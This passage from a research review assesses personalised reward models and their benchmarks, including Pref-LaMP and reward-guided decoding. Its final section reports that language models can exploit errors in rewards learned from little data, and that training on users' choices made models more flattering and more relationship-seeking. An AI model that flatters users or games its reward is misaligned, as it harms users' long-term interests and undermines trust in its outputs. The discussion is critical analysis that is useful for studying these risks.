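Ma and colleagues argue that the two responses differ only in personal fit, but their human ratings also show a difference in general quality. Chosen responses averaged 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. In one example, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation, while the rejected one suggests changing the research topic and doesn't mention telling the supervisor. Most readers would probably prefer the chosen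 response without knowing anything about the student.

Style also predicts some of the answers. A simple classifier that saw only how often each response used common words such as "the" and "of" was right on 61 to 65% of pairs, and several reward models scored only slightly higher.

The benchmark has only one question per person, so it cannot test how well a model learns from someone's past choices. Ma and colleagues had to adapt VPL and PAL to use written profiles instead. Among the models they fine-tuned, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without a summary of the user's persona was the most accurate in all three subjects.

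### Whether accuracy predicts useful output

Ma and colleagues describe accuracy on their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how well a reward model guides a language model. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by how well the resulting answers covered each person's points. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. With six models, a correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The least accurate reward model led to the second-best answers with both methods.

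Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which steers a language model as it writes. At each step, the system adds a multiple of the personal reward to the log-probability of each candidate token $v$ and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

They then measured how often this combined score ranked a person's chosen response above the rejected one. On the summaries, the Kendall correlation between the reward model's own accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. On PRISM it was 0.17 to 0.29. Each correlation is based on only about eight methods, and both accuracies are for ranking existing responses, not writing new ones.

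Pref-LaMP tests the generated text directly. It contains researchers' abstracts, with each author's own title as the chosen response and the title of a paper with a similar abstract as the rejected one. Rezk and colleagues used reward models to guide language models in writing new titles, then scored each title with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words it shares with the author's. The correlation between reward model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative, from −0.11 to −0.15.

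When a 7B language model was guided by either the pooled reward model or LoRe, its titles had a ROUGE-1 score of 46.0, although the accuracies of the pooled model and LoRe differed by 19 points. The language model scored 45.5 without guidance and 48.9 when given relevant examples of the author's earlier preferences instead. Yet the pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time.

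Pref-LaMP is a narrow test of personal preference. A model can often reject the wrong title because it doesn't fit the abstract, which may be why the pooled model reaches 85%. Scoring by word overlap also penalises good titles that differ from the author's. Reward-guided decoding requires reward models to score unfinished text, which most aren't trained to do, so accuracy might predict results better with another method.

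### Mistaken and harmful preferences

A model that fits one person's choices closely will also fit their mistakes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a personalised reward model, warns that training on one user's feedback may amplify extreme preferences, and that a language model can more easily exploit errors in a reward learned from little data. The kind of shrinkage PEBS uses reduces the effect of a few odd ratings, but it also pulls the estimates for people who really are unusual towards the average.

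Dong and colleagues found that training a general reward model on individual users reduced its performance on RewardBench's safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. The large losses came from training on simulated users with strongly differing preferences. Performance hardly changed when the model was trained on the real summary annotators.

People may also reward behaviour that is bad for them. In PRISM-X, training on participants' choices made language models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits, which people reward in short conversations, could do harm over time. Training on pooled choices had the same effect, so avoiding individual models would not prevent it.

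*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) replies that developers can personalise within safety limits that apply to everyone. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model. Such limits could block dangerous answers, but they would be less effective against flattery, because a single flattering response is usually harmless.
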